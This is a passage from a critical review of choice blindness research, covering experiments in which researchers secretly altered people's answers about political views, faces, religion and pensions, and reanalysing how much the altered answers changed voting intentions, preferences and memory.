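An election can show whether altered answers affect anything beyond the conversation about them. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, recruited 162 voters in Malmö and Lund during the final stretch of the 2010 Swedish general election, and excluded two because the trick failed. Voters marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line that ran from certain support for the Social Democrats and Greens to certain support for the conservative coalition, with undecided in the middle. They then rated 12 policy statements on which the two coalitions disagreed, for instance that petrol taxes should go up.

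While he did this, the experimenter secretly filled in a second, adhesive-backed sheet with answers that favoured the other coalition. When the participant returned his form, the experimenter placed a notebook over it with the second sheet hidden underneath, and the false answers stuck on top of the real ones. The participant then explained several of the altered answers as his own. Next the experimenter laid a transparent coloured template over the form, and together they counted how many answers favoured each coalition. After commenting on the total, the participant marked his voting intention again. A control group of 47 people went through the same steps with their real answers, and the other 113 got altered ones.

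The experimenters altered an average of 6.8 answers per person, moving them by about 36 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. Participants discussed about four of these and corrected 22% of them. They again blamed their own misreading or a slip of the pen, and only one person suspected that anyone had tampered with her answers.

After the corrections, the total still contradicted the participant's original position in 92% of cases, and all of these participants accepted it as their own. Hall and colleagues call this result both obvious and remarkable, but it is more obvious than remarkable. Participants had watched the experimenter add up the answers, so if they thought the answers were theirs, they had to think the total was too. They had also discussed only four of the altered answers, which left nearly three per person that affected the total but that they never had to explain. The 92%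 therefore mostly reflects how few answers people corrected, and should not count as a second, independent failure to notice.

The voting intentions are more informative. According to Hall and colleagues, 48% of the people with altered answers were "willing to consider a coalition shift". Nobody had asked them whether they would consider one. The researchers reached this figure by adding up four groups, whose rounded shares come to 47%:

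| Voting intention before | Voting intention after | Share of the 113 |
|---|---|---|
| One coalition | The other coalition | 10% |
| One coalition | Undecided | 19% |
| Undecided | One coalition | 6% |
| Undecided | Undecided | 12% |

The altered answers cannot explain the 12% who were undecided throughout, because those voters were open to either side before the experimenter changed anything. The alterations may not explain much of the 6% either, because undecided voters who discuss policy for a while may well form a preference anyway. The 6% moved 12 millimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 27. That spread suggests some of these six or seven people moved away from the altered total.

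The altered answers probably caused most of the changes among the 29% who began with a coalition and ended up undecided or on the other side. The controls discussed their real answers and also saw a total, but their intentions moved an average of only 1.7 millimetres toward that total, compared with 15.9 millimetres for the people with altered answers. The standard deviation among the controls was about 10 millimetres. The people who switched coalition moved an average of 71 millimetres and those who became undecided moved 27, so changes of that size must have been rare among the controls. Some voters close to the middle may have drifted into the undecided group anyway, so the manipulation probably accounts for a little less than 29%.

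Hall and colleagues contrast their 48% with polls in which at most 10% of Swedish voters were open to changing sides. But 18% of their own participants marked themselves undecided at the start, so part of the gap existed before any manipulation. The sample was also young, averaging 30 years old, and came from two cities in the same region. The results suggest that false feedback moved somewhat more than a quarter of the participants in this sample out of their political camp for at least a few minutes.

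The design does not separate the effect of the altered answers from the effect of the altered total. People moved further when the total was more lopsided, such as 10 to 2 rather than 7 to 5, but either effect could explain this. A third group with a false total but unaltered answers would have helped, though this would have been hard to run because participants could check the total.

Around half of the people who were not influenced said they ignored the total because of their ideological identity or how they had voted before. Some who had kept their voting intention still seemed relieved when they learned of the trick. One said, "pheeew… I'm not a social democrat after all!", so he had apparently taken the total as real evidence about himself.

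### No change of vote in Argentina

*The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes the Swedish election study as a proof of concept. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports two versions of it, run before the second round of Argentina's 2015 presidential election, in which the governing party's Daniel Scioli faced Mauricio Macri. Argentine parties do not divide neatly into left and right, so the researchers chose 12 statements that separated supporters of the president, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, from her opponents.

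In the first version, three trained magicians approached people in Buenos Aires and switched their questionnaires much as the Swedish researchers had. The 56 participants explained 131 altered answers and detected 40% of the alterations. Forty-eight participants accepted at least one. They then saw a total that placed them on the side they did not intend to vote for, and none of those who had a candidate at the start changed their vote.

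The Swedish and Argentine studies used different voting questions. Swedish participants marked their voting intention on a line, so someone whose support had weakened could move the mark a few centimetres. Argentine participants had to choose Scioli, Macri, or a blank or contested ballot, so someone who had become less sure of a candidate had no good way to show it. With the Argentine question, the Swedish researchers would have missed much of the movement towards the middle.

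They would still have seen the 10% who switched coalition. If one in ten Argentines had been willing to switch, the chance of finding none among 56 people would have been well under 1%. Even with a true rate of 6%, which is near the lowest plausible rate given the Swedish sample, it would have been about 3%. The question format therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the difference. Perhaps people are more attached to a candidate in a polarized two-person race than to one of two coalitions of parties. The Argentine participants mentioned strong feelings against voting for the other side, or said that the questions had not touched on their real political beliefs. Some Swedes who resisted the total also gave the second reason.

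The other version ran online and was far larger, with 3,106 people completing it. After participants rated the 12 statements, the program showed them four of their answers again. For the 2,472 people in the treatment group, it altered the second and fourth of these, replacing any answer on the agreeing side of the 0 to 100 scale with a 40 and any answer on the disagreeing side with a 60. Participants rated their confidence in each answer and then said whether they wanted to change it. The researchers counted an altered answer as detected if the participant wanted to change it.

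By this measure, participants detected 45% of the alterations. They also wanted to change about 7% of the unaltered answers. If they changed their minds equally often about altered answers, the true detection rate would be about 41%, almost the same as on the street. More people dropped out of the treatment group (33%) than the control group (27%), so some who noticed may have left before the end, which would make the recorded rate slightly too low.

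At the end, the program told participants that a complex algorithm had found their opinions closer to the candidate they did not intend to vote for. Afterward, 5% of the treatment group and 3.9% of the control group changed their voting intention, a difference that chance could easily produce. This is a weaker test than the Swedish one, because participants can dismiss an algorithm they know nothing about more easily than a total they have just helped to count. The researchers also gave this message to participants who had caught both alterations. The street version, in which participants did see the count, is therefore the more serious failure to replicate the Swedish shift, despite having so few people.

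### American candidates and religious beliefs

While the researchers in Sweden and Argentina tried to move people to the other side, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, tried to move people to the middle. During the week of the first presidential debate of 2016, they asked people in and around New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as courageous, diplomatic and trustworthy. For each trait, participants marked a point on a line that had a picture of one candidate at each end. For 69 of the 122 people in the analysis, the experimenters pasted on a copy of the answers in which most of the ratings were closer to the midpoint.

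Participants explained about three altered ratings each and corrected 12% of them, the lowest rate in any of these surveys. One man had rated "experienced" 94% of the way towards Clinton. When he saw 59% instead, he explained that Trump was a successful businessman and Clinton had spent years in office, so both were really experienced. The experimenter then told participants that most of their answers were "open-minded" and asked if they knew why. Two judges agreed that 94% of participants justified this description. In the control group, 90% justified their real totals.

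These alterations required less of people than the Swedish ones. The man with the 94% rating could believe that both candidates were experienced and still think Clinton far more so, so his explanation did not contradict his first answer. "Open-minded" is also a compliment, and Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge that people might have reacted differently to being called "wishy-washy". The 94% is good evidence that people will explain a flattering description of themselves, but much weaker evidence that they had become more moderate.

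Participants' later judgments suggest that the altered answers had not made their views more moderate. When they rated how competent each candidate was as a leader, the average gap between the two candidates was 53 points among people with altered answers and 48 among controls. The difference was not statistically significant, and a moderating effect would have made the gap smaller among people with altered answers.

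Nearly nine in ten of the New York participants planned to vote for Clinton, so the researchers repeated the experiment online with 498 Americans a few days before the election. They altered five ratings for each of the 405 people in the experimental group and asked everyone to check their answers. People corrected 41% of the alterations. Clinton supporters corrected an average of 2.32 and Trump supporters 2.36. These averages don't support the idea that one camp is much more gullible than the other, though the margins of error allow a difference of about half an answer in either direction. Just over 70% of each camp justified a total that made them appear open-minded. Again, the alterations had no significant effect on how people compared the two candidates overall.

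| Survey | How the researchers altered answers | Altered answers that people corrected | Later overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral views on paper, Sweden (Hall and colleagues, 2012) | Reversed the statement | Just under half, including reports afterwards | Not measured |
| Policies on paper, Sweden (Hall and colleagues, 2013) | Moved the rating to the other side | 22% | Voting intention shifted |
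| Policies on paper, Argentina (Rieznik and colleagues) | Moved the rating to the other side | 40% | Nobody switched candidate |
| Policies online, Argentina (Rieznik and colleagues) | Moved the rating to the other side | 45% | No significant change of vote |
| Candidates on paper, US (Strandberg and colleagues) | Moved the rating towards the middle | 12% | No effect on rated competence |
| Candidates online, US (Strandberg and colleagues) | Moved the rating towards the middle | 41% | No effect on overall preference |

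The basic finding replicates well across three countries, on paper and on screens. In each survey, people let more than half of the altered answers stand, but the rate of correction varies a good deal. Strandberg and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference between their own two experiments. People know that websites malfunction, but they have rarely seen marks on paper change. The online participants checked their answers silently instead of defending them aloud, and the instruction to look again may have made them more alert. They were also closer to election day. The Argentine results count somewhat against the first explanation, because moving from paper to a screen made little difference there.

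The American participants also varied widely around the average detection rate of 41%. Of the 405 people, 154 (38%) caught none of the five alterations and 71 (18%) caught all of them. If each person had had a 41% chance of catching each alteration, independently of the others, about 7% would have caught none and about 1% would have caught all five. Some participants may have been more attentive or had more obvious alterations to catch, and some may have started checking carefully after the first error.

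Later political surveys have not reproduced the Swedish shift in voting intention. The American experiments did not test it closely, because they pushed people less and asked a different question. But the results from Argentina and the United States suggest that people who accept a false answer about a policy or a trait often keep the same choice of candidate. People can prefer a candidate for many reasons that a list of 12 statements would not cover.

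In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) altered people's answers to questions about religion, such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good in the world. Across three studies, a substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers. Religious attitudes measured afterwards had shifted in the direction of the alteration by more than one standard deviation, a large effect by the usual conventions of psychology.

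The effect may have been so much larger here because the later questions, like the altered answers, were about religion, whereas the Argentines and Americans had to judge a candidate. A person who has just defended the view that religion does more harm than good will find it awkward to praise religion afterwards, but a voter who has defended one of the other side's policies can still vote as usual.

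McKay and colleagues say that their method avoids demand characteristics, the cues that lead people to act as they think the experimenter wants. The switch removes the most obvious cue, since participants who don't know about it can't guess that the researchers hope to change their minds. But participants may still want to appear consistent, and one who believes that the experimenter has his earlier answers on record may adjust his later ones to match, whatever he thinks privately. Researchers have also used follow-up surveys to examine whether the changes persist after the conversation.

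### Do strong opinions protect an answer?

People may miss some changes because they did not care much about their answers, but this does not seem to explain all the results. In the 2012 survey, people were more likely to object on the spot the further their rating lay from the midpoint, with a correlation of 0.25 for the principles and 0.45 for the current issues. But 31.4% of the reversals at the ends of the scale went uncorrected. In those cases, someone who had completely agreed or completely disagreed with a statement accepted the most extreme opposite answer.

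The correlation is hard to interpret because a reversal moves extreme ratings further. A 9 becomes a 1, a shift of 8 points, while a 6 becomes a 4, a shift of only 2. People may notice the reversal of a 9 more often because they hold the opinion more firmly, or because the change is bigger. Hall and colleagues point out that the correlation might vanish if every rating moved the same distance, for example from 9 to 4 and from 8 to 3.

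The Swedish election study provides some indirect evidence. The experimenters decided how far to move each answer, and the answers that people corrected had not been moved further than the ones they left uncorrected. If distance makes no difference, the correlation in the moral survey must reflect the strength of the opinion. But the experimenters were trying to make the whole set of false answers believable, and may have avoided the changes that people would have caught most easily. Their result therefore can't rule out an effect of distance.

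In Argentina, too, people caught more alterations to answers they felt strongly about. Online, they detected about 25% when their original answer was close to neutral, and the rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for the strongest answers. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that it is "extremely hard, almost impossible" to trick someone who agrees very strongly with a statement. That goes too far, since participants in the Swedish moral survey missed almost a third of the alterations to their most extreme answers. The Argentine design has the same problem with distance. Every agreeing answer became a 40, so an answer of 100 moved by 60 points and an answer of 55 moved by 15.

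Each Argentine camp was better than the other at detecting changes to answers on the issues central to its own campaign. Government supporters did better on six statements about social programmes, the distribution of wealth and other economic measures, while opposition voters did better on two statements about accusations that the government was corrupt. The distance between the original and altered answers may also play a part, because people probably gave more extreme answers on their own side's favourite topics. Still, it is plausible that people have a few positions they know they hold, and notice changes to those much more reliably than changes to the rest.

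People's general descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to whether they will notice altered answers. In the moral survey, people who said they had strong moral opinions corrected no more reversals than others. In the Swedish election study, political engagement and certainty made no difference to corrections either, and McKay and colleagues found that religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect the alterations. A person can care deeply about politics without having a firm view on the length of parental leave. The 2012 paper considers whether an answer that someone fails to defend was ever an attitude, but expresses reluctance to conclude that half of Sweden has no opinions on the main moral issues in the news.

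### Less confidence in the altered answers

The online study in Argentina also made it possible to look for traces of the original opinion in people who corrected nothing. About a third of the treatment group, 816 people, missed both alterations. Of these, 60% reported less confidence in both altered answers than in either of the two real ones. If the alterations had not affected confidence, about one in six would have done so, because each of the six possible pairs of answers would have been equally likely to rank lowest.

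Part of this difference arises because the program always put the false answers at 40 or 60, and people tend to be less confident in answers close to neutral. Rieznik and colleagues therefore compared the undetected altered answers only with real answers in about the same position. Average confidence was 74.2 out of 100 for the altered answers and 80.4 for the real ones, and it was lower for the altered answers on each of the 12 statements.

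The researchers call this "unconscious detection of self-deception" and propose that a separate mechanism in the brain monitors the explanations we give ourselves. A simpler explanation also fits the results. Someone shown a mild agreement as his own answer may reconsider the statement and find that he doesn't quite agree. He would then report lower confidence without having detected the change, consciously or unconsciously. Some participants may also have suspected an error and not bothered to correct it, which would be covert detection. Under either explanation, the displayed answer had not fully replaced the person's own evaluation of the statement.

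The supermarket shoppers, by contrast, were just as confident about a switched jam as about the one they had chosen. People may retain more of an opinion than of a taste, or the larger sample may have made it possible to detect a difference too small to show up among 177 shoppers. A drop of six points out of 100 is small, and most people who did not correct an altered answer were still fairly sure of it.

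## Follow-up studies of whether the switched answer lasts

A person who accepts a switched answer may go along with it only during the conversation, or may come to hold the view. The Swedish voting study could not show which, because the researchers measured the shift within minutes and then revealed the trick. In Argentina there was no shift to follow up. In other experiments, researchers asked people the same questions again after delays of a few minutes to about two weeks.

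### Choosing between the same faces again

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people. They again used 15 pairs of women's faces and switched three of the six choices that people had to explain. After each explanation, participants rated the face in their hand from 1 to 10, then the other face. Participants then chose from all 15 pairs again, without any switches, before rating every face one at a time.

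When there had been no switch, people picked the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a switch, they picked their original choice again only 56.6% of the time. The rate was 82.5% when they had detected the switch and 43.8% when they had not, so after an undetected switch they picked the face they had first rejected slightly more often than not. But if the switch had completely reversed their preferences, they would have picked their original choice only about 7% of the time.

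In the final ratings, people scored their original choice 1.2 points above the other face when the faces had not been switched, but only 0.2 points above it when they had. The difference between these gaps is 0.73 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. Most of it came from higher ratings for the face people had first rejected but later thought they had chosen. Ratings of their original choice did not clearly fall.

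A switch also gives people a longer look at the rejected face, and people often come to like things just from seeing them more. Johansson and colleagues tested this with 40 more people. Half did the card trick without the ratings, and their consistency fell from 83.3% when there was no switch to about 62% when there was one. The other half were sometimes openly given the rejected photograph and looked at it for ten seconds. Their consistency fell from 88.3% to 78.3%, which is not statistically significant. Exposure may still explain part of the effect, because the 60 choices behind each percentage are too few to reliably distinguish a drop of 22 points from a drop of 10. The researchers' conclusion that exposure cannot be the mechanism is therefore too strong.

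### Apparent change in a stable preference

The study was also meant to answer a statistical objection to older research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, which goes back to Brehm in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Ratings tend to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one.

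Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that ratings of chosen and rejected items can move apart even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman gives two records a 7, but her ratings vary a little from day to day and she likes the second record slightly better. She will probably choose the second record and rate it higher next time, because she liked it better all along. A researcher who uses her choice to label the records "chosen" and "rejected" will then see the ratings move apart and may think that the choice caused it.

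Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, reproduced the pattern in a computer simulation of hypothetical participants with fixed preferences and slightly random ratings. Chen and Risen also found it in real people who rated everything twice before choosing. Their ratings moved apart in the direction of the choice they later made. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, found that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although a version of it holds in a particular case. Neither the simulation nor the experiment depends on the proof.

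Choosing does seem to have some real effect on preferences. Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 in an earlier review of conventional studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, estimated it at 0.40 from 43 experiments with 2,191 people. The effect may not extend to every kind of choice, since *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large preregistered experiment on decisions under risk, found no support for it.

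Random assignment of the switch answers the objection. Switched and unswitched trials both begin with a free choice that reveals equally much about the person's preferences, so that choice can't explain why consistency was 93.3% in unswitched trials and 56.6% in switched ones. Johansson and colleagues also regrouped their data by whether the face they presented as the person's choice had been on the left or the right. Since they had switched exactly half of the six pairs, the side was unrelated to which face the person preferred. People still tended to favour whichever face the experimenter had presented as their choice, and the effect on the final ratings was again 0.73 standard deviations.

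Looking only at undetected switches removes this protection. People probably miss more switches when they have no strong preference, and they would be less consistent about those pairs even without a switch. The 43.8% figure may therefore overstate the effect of an undetected switch. The 56.6% figure does not have this problem because it includes every switch.

### Six minutes and two weeks

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, raised another doubt about the Lund results. Right after a switch, the Lund participants always rated the supposedly chosen face before the other one. If some people give a higher score to whichever face they rate first, that habit would look like a change in preference, and it could carry over into their later ratings.

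In their own experiment, Taya and colleagues had 32 people in Singapore choose between 20 pairs of faces on a computer. Participants typed reasons for ten of their choices, five of which the program had switched. They rated the faces individually only after making all their choices, typically about six minutes after seeing each pair. The researchers then measured how far each person's ratings favoured the originally chosen face, in standard deviations of that person's ratings. The table gives the results for the 25 people who rated the faces again online, an average of 16 days later.

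| Type of choice | Advantage of the original choice, same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Not explained | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained, no switch | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained after a switch | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the first day, explaining a real choice strengthened the preference and explaining a switched one weakened it, so the order of the ratings can't be the whole explanation for the Lund results. The time people spent looking at a face didn't predict the change either, which is some evidence against the exposure explanation. But people still liked their original choice better on average. They rated the rejected face higher in 23.8% of the switched pairs and 14.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

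After two weeks, the three kinds of choice looked the same. Most of the change had evidently disappeared, though with 25 people a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

It is less clear how many of these people had missed the switches. They objected at once to 16.9% of the switches. Twelve people caught at least one, but seven of these missed a later one, and only one person caught all five. After the ratings, another 12 people described the switches in a questionnaire about problems with the task. So 24 of the 32 had reported them in some form before the researchers explained what they had done. Some of them may already have suspected something while rating the faces.

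### Remembering the wrong choice

If people's later preferences depend on what they believe they chose, a switch should also affect their memory of the choice. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson tested this in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task* (2015). On a screen, 37 students each saw 36 pairs of faces and chose one face from each pair. The program switched eight of the choices. Participants explained each choice by clicking on a feature such as "eyes" or "mouth", or they could click "I actually prefer the other face". This option made it easy to object, and participants caught 62.8% of the switches, a far higher rate than in the other face studies.

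After a 15-minute break, participants saw one face from each pair next to a new face made by blending photographs. They had to say which of the two they had seen before, and then whether they had chosen it. They recognized the right face about 89% of the time, and did just as well for pairs where they had missed a switch. Evidently, they missed the switches for some reason other than failing to take in the faces.

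Their memory of which face they had chosen was worse. They were right 78.1% of the time when there had been no switch, 61.8% after a switch, and 43.6% after an undetected switch. Pärnamets and colleagues emphasize that the last figure is worse than random guessing, but it comes from only about 110 trials, and guessing would quite often produce a result that low. In many of these cases people may have remembered the false choice, or they may have lost track of what they chose. The drop from 78.1% to 61.8% is firmer evidence that the switches distorted memory, because the 61.8% figure includes detected switches as well as undetected ones.

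A false rating may not have the same effect as a switched face. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach showed people altered versions of the ratings they had given to faces. According to Pärnamets and colleagues, seeing the altered ratings did not make people worse at recalling their real ones later.

### Political answers after a week

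The longest-lasting effects in these studies were on political opinions. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues ran two nearly identical experiments with 140 and 232 people, mostly in their early twenties. Participants used a tablet to rate 12 statements about health care, education and the environment on a scale from 0 to 100, such as that the Swedish state should take back control of schools from municipalities.

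The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The program had moved two of these answers across the midpoint, to a random position between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. All participants read each statement aloud and said how far they agreed with it according to the rating on the screen. Half only acknowledged their answers like this, while the other half also had to explain them. Any participant could correct a rating by pressing a button.

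Participants rated the same statements on paper, mixed in with new ones, a few minutes later and again about a week later. The researchers revealed the alterations only after the last rating.

People corrected about half of the altered answers, and their answers to those questions moved little afterwards, as did the unaltered ones. In the two experiments combined, people who accepted an altered answer and only acknowledged it moved about 20 points towards it within minutes, and were still about 10 points from their original answer a week later. For people who had explained the altered answer, the shifts were about 30 and 20 points. After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer, compared with 12% and 17% of the unaltered answers.

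As in the face studies, though, people decided which alterations to accept. In the first experiment, they had been less confident in the answers whose alterations they accepted (56 out of 100) than in those whose alterations they corrected (70). Less confident answers also tended to be closer to the midpoint, so some of them might have crossed it without any alteration.

Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids this problem, because the program picked at random which to alter. In the first experiment, the altered answers had moved about 13 points further than the others after a few minutes and 5 points further after a week. In the second, the differences were 12 and 7 points. If the alterations had no lasting effect on the answers people corrected, these differences came entirely from the half they accepted, and the average effect on an accepted answer after a week would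 be about 9 points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. That is close to what Strandberg and colleagues report, so selection doesn't explain the lasting shift.

### Does explaining the answer add to the shift?

Strandberg and colleagues conclude that attitudes changed much more when people had to give reasons. The evidence is weaker here, because it again depends on the altered answers that people accepted. In both experiments, people who had to explain their answers corrected about 55% of the alterations, compared with about 45% for people who only had to acknowledge their answers. Perhaps having to give reasons led some people with firm opinions to notice the error. The accepted answers in that group would then include a larger share of weak opinions, which are easier to change.

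Across all altered answers, including the corrected ones, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift in each experiment, and neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.23 and 0.085). This comparison probably understates the effect of explaining on people who accept an alteration, since it also counts the additional people who corrected theirs. The two estimates are similar, so I would not dismiss the effect, but its size is uncertain.

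In the second experiment, people explained their answers for between 36 seconds and more than four minutes. When they accepted the altered answer, speaking time made no detectable difference to how far their views shifted, although one might expect longer explanations to produce larger shifts if the arguments themselves were changing people's minds. Among people who corrected the altered answer, those who spoke for longer moved further towards it. Strandberg and colleagues think these people often began to defend the answer before realizing it was wrong.

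### Self-perception or dissonance

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people's preferences follow their choices. According to Bem's self-perception theory (1967), people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they have said and done. A man who sees that he rated a proposal at 75 infers that he must favour it. According to Festinger's cognitive dissonance theory (1957), people feel uncomfortable when their attitudes conflict with their behaviour, and they change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort.

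Self-perception theory predicts that people's attitudes will follow what they believe they said, even if they didn't say it. The theory doesn't require people to feel discomfort, and those who reject the false answer have no reason to change. Most of the findings fit this. Attitudes shifted when people merely acknowledged an altered answer, and corrected answers barely changed. In Singapore, even an accurate reminder of a choice, together with an explanation, strengthened the preference.

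Strandberg and colleagues note that the shift after a few minutes was about half the distance the program had moved the answers. People can't have relied only on the answer they were shown, or they would have moved all the way to it. The researchers suggest that people combine that answer with a memory of their original attitude. This would be fairly reasonable, because a record of one's own answer is nearly always correct.

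Dissonance theory has trouble explaining why an undetected switch would change later choices. Suppose a woman chooses a smiling face and is given a photograph of a solemn one. If she notices, she can resolve the conflict by saying that she has the wrong photograph. If she doesn't notice, it is hard to see what conflict she could feel between her choice and the photograph. The theory seems to predict the most change in people who notice the switch and keep quiet. Yet in the Lund face study, later choices changed least among people who reported a switch.

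But a defender of dissonance theory can reasonably reply that the woman now believes she chose the solemn face and turned down the smiling one. She can still see things she dislikes about the solemn face and likes about the smiling one, and these conflict with the choice she thinks she made. So even without knowing about the switch, she can feel the ordinary discomfort of having given something up. That discomfort might even be stronger than usual, because she preferred the smiling face.

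Johansson and colleagues prefer the self-perception explanation, mainly because early pupil measurements showed no sign of surprise or mental effort after undetected switches. They acknowledge that the two theories make almost identical predictions and that more experiments are needed. The pupil results are better evidence against a strong reaction to the switch itself than against the ordinary discomfort that follows a choice, which people could also feel on unswitched trials.

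## Experiments that vary the setting, the topic and the questioner

In the original study with photographs, participants objected at once to 13% of the switches. In later experiments, people caught from about 10% to 85% of switches, depending partly on the topic, who asked the questions and how they asked them.

### Stolen bikes and chocolate

People are fairly good at catching false records of what they have done. In *Yes, I have sometimes stolen bikes*, Sauerland, Schell and colleagues (2013) had 67 people answer 18 questions about rules they had broken. An experimenter then questioned them about four of their answers, after secretly changing two. Participants objected at once to 85% of the 134 changes, and in retrospect they accepted only 13. In a second experiment, 37 people had the interview a week after the questionnaire. They objected at once to 63.5% of the 74 changes, and in retrospect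 they accepted 3.

Someone who has never stolen a bike can reject a record that says he has, even if he has forgotten which box he ticked. He can't check a preference between two strangers' faces against his past, because he had no preference until he saw them. But a week's delay should have made little difference if people had compared the record only with their past, so they were probably also relying on their memory of the questionnaire. Part of the gap between two such small groups may be chance, though. A false record of theft also gives a person a strong reason to object.

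Somerville and McGowan (2016), in *Can chocolate cure blindness?*, had children aged 8 to 12 choose between women's faces and between chocolates. The children showed the usual choice blindness for faces, but only 10–20% failed to notice when the experimenters switched the chocolates. Children who liked chocolate more were more likely to notice, but it made no difference how strongly they preferred one chocolate to another or whether they received the one they chose.

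The children did not catch more switches when they were going to eat the chocolate, which suggests that minding getting the wrong one was not why they caught them. Perhaps children who love chocolate know the products better and can name the one they picked. That would fit the suggestion from the supermarket study that names help people catch a switch.

### Choices with consequences

*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of whether personal relevance helps people notice a switch. On a computer, 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16 chose between pictures of classroom chairs, blackboards and other school items. The researchers told about half of them that the headmaster planned changes at the school and that their choices would influence him. The others saw the same pictures with no mention of their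 school. The program then switched the chosen chair. Only 11.1% of the pupils who thought their choice counted objected at once, compared with 9.5% of the others. When a later questionnaire asked whether they thought someone had manipulated their choices, the totals rose to 57.8% and 54.8%. With so few pupils, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the results show no sign of a large one.

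In a second experiment, 117 children aged 7 to 10 chose between toys. They caught 57% of the switches at once when they had been asked which toy they liked better, and 51% when they had been asked which animal was faster or which food was sweeter. That difference could be due to chance, and the tasks also differed, since only the first was a matter of preference rather than fact.

The researchers suggest that the choices may have mattered too little to both groups. The younger children were at least excited about the toys, while the adolescents showed no excitement about the chairs, which might help explain why the children caught far more switches. But the children could also tell the experimenter that she had made a mistake, whereas the adolescents had to write their objection on a sheet meant for the reasons behind their choices.

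### Pension funds

*Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports an experiment on pension choices, which matter more than choices of toys, though these were hypothetical. The researchers gave 98 adults in Ireland brochures from fictional pension companies modelled on real ones. For each company, participants picked three to six funds and divided their contribution among them. One experimenter typed the portfolio into a computer, and about five seconds later it appeared on a screen for the participant to explain. In the second of five rounds, the experimenter replaced one fund with a similar one. In the fourth, the replacement was much riskier or much safer than the original.

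Participants caught 24.5% of the similar replacements. The session ended for anyone who caught one, and the remaining participants caught 33.8% of the dissimilar replacements. Altogether, half of the participants caught a switch. McLaughlin and Somerville report that people caught significantly more of the dissimilar replacements, but they assumed that everyone who caught a similar one would also have caught a dissimilar one. Without that assumption, the gap is small enough to be due to chance, although the most observant participants had already left by the fourth round.

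People who took longer over their portfolios caught more switches, by about 4 percentage points per extra minute, and each additional fund lowered detection by about 6 points. The study offers only mixed support for the idea that knowing a subject helps people notice a switch. Each correct answer on a short financial quiz raised detection by about 8 points, but people who already had a pension were 25 points less likely to catch a switch, even though they tended to do better on the quiz. McLaughlin and Somerville suggest that pension holders were less interested in the task.

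The explanations differed from those in the face studies. Of the 115 that followed an undetected switch, 62% described the fund the person had originally chosen and only 20% fitted the replacement. One participant, whose bond fund had become a biotech fund, said the biotech fund was quite safe because of its European government bonds. This person remembered the reason for the original choice but did not realise that the name on the screen referred to a different product.

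The material may explain this. Someone holding a photograph of a face can find something new in it to praise. The experimenters had taken the brochures away before the portfolio appeared, so participants had little to rely on except the funds' names and their own memory.

### Strong opinions and confident ones

In the Swedish moral survey, people objected more often when their original rating was extreme, but reversing an extreme rating also moves it further. Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, separated the extremity of the rating from the distance it was moved. They had 118 people rate 12 political statements on a tablet from 0 to 100, then explain six of their answers. The program had moved three of those six answers across the midpoint to a random position on the other side.

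Participants corrected 58.4% of the altered answers. Each altered answer had moved by its original distance from the midpoint plus a random distance past it. The estimated effect of the original distance on correction was about three times that of the random distance. The two effects should have been about equal if people noticed only the total distance, so strong opinions do seem to make people somewhat more likely to correct an altered answer, regardless of how far it moved.

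The participants had also rated how important each issue was to them and how confident they were in their view. Neither rating clearly predicted correction once the analysis took extremity into account, though the estimate for confidence was positive but very uncertain. In the group's 2018 study, people had been less confident in the answers whose alterations they accepted, and Marchant and colleagues cite a study of facial identity in which confidence predicted detection. Confidence is probably associated with detection, but it is unclear whether it helps predict detection once the strength of the opinion is known.

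People who correct an answer don't always recognize that the record is wrong. In 29% of the corrections, participants said they had changed their minds. In the rest, they blamed the equipment or their own misreading. Yet the new ratings were on average within 10 points of the original ones, so people who corrected an answer could reproduce their opinion quite accurately, even if some thought it was new.

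### Experimenters who seem incompetent

In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne drew attention to demand characteristics, the cues to what a researcher expects. The request for reasons in a choice blindness experiment is such a cue, since the cooperative response is to give some. A participant who feels that something is off might keep quiet out of politeness, or might decide that he must be mistaken because he assumes researchers don't mix up their photographs.

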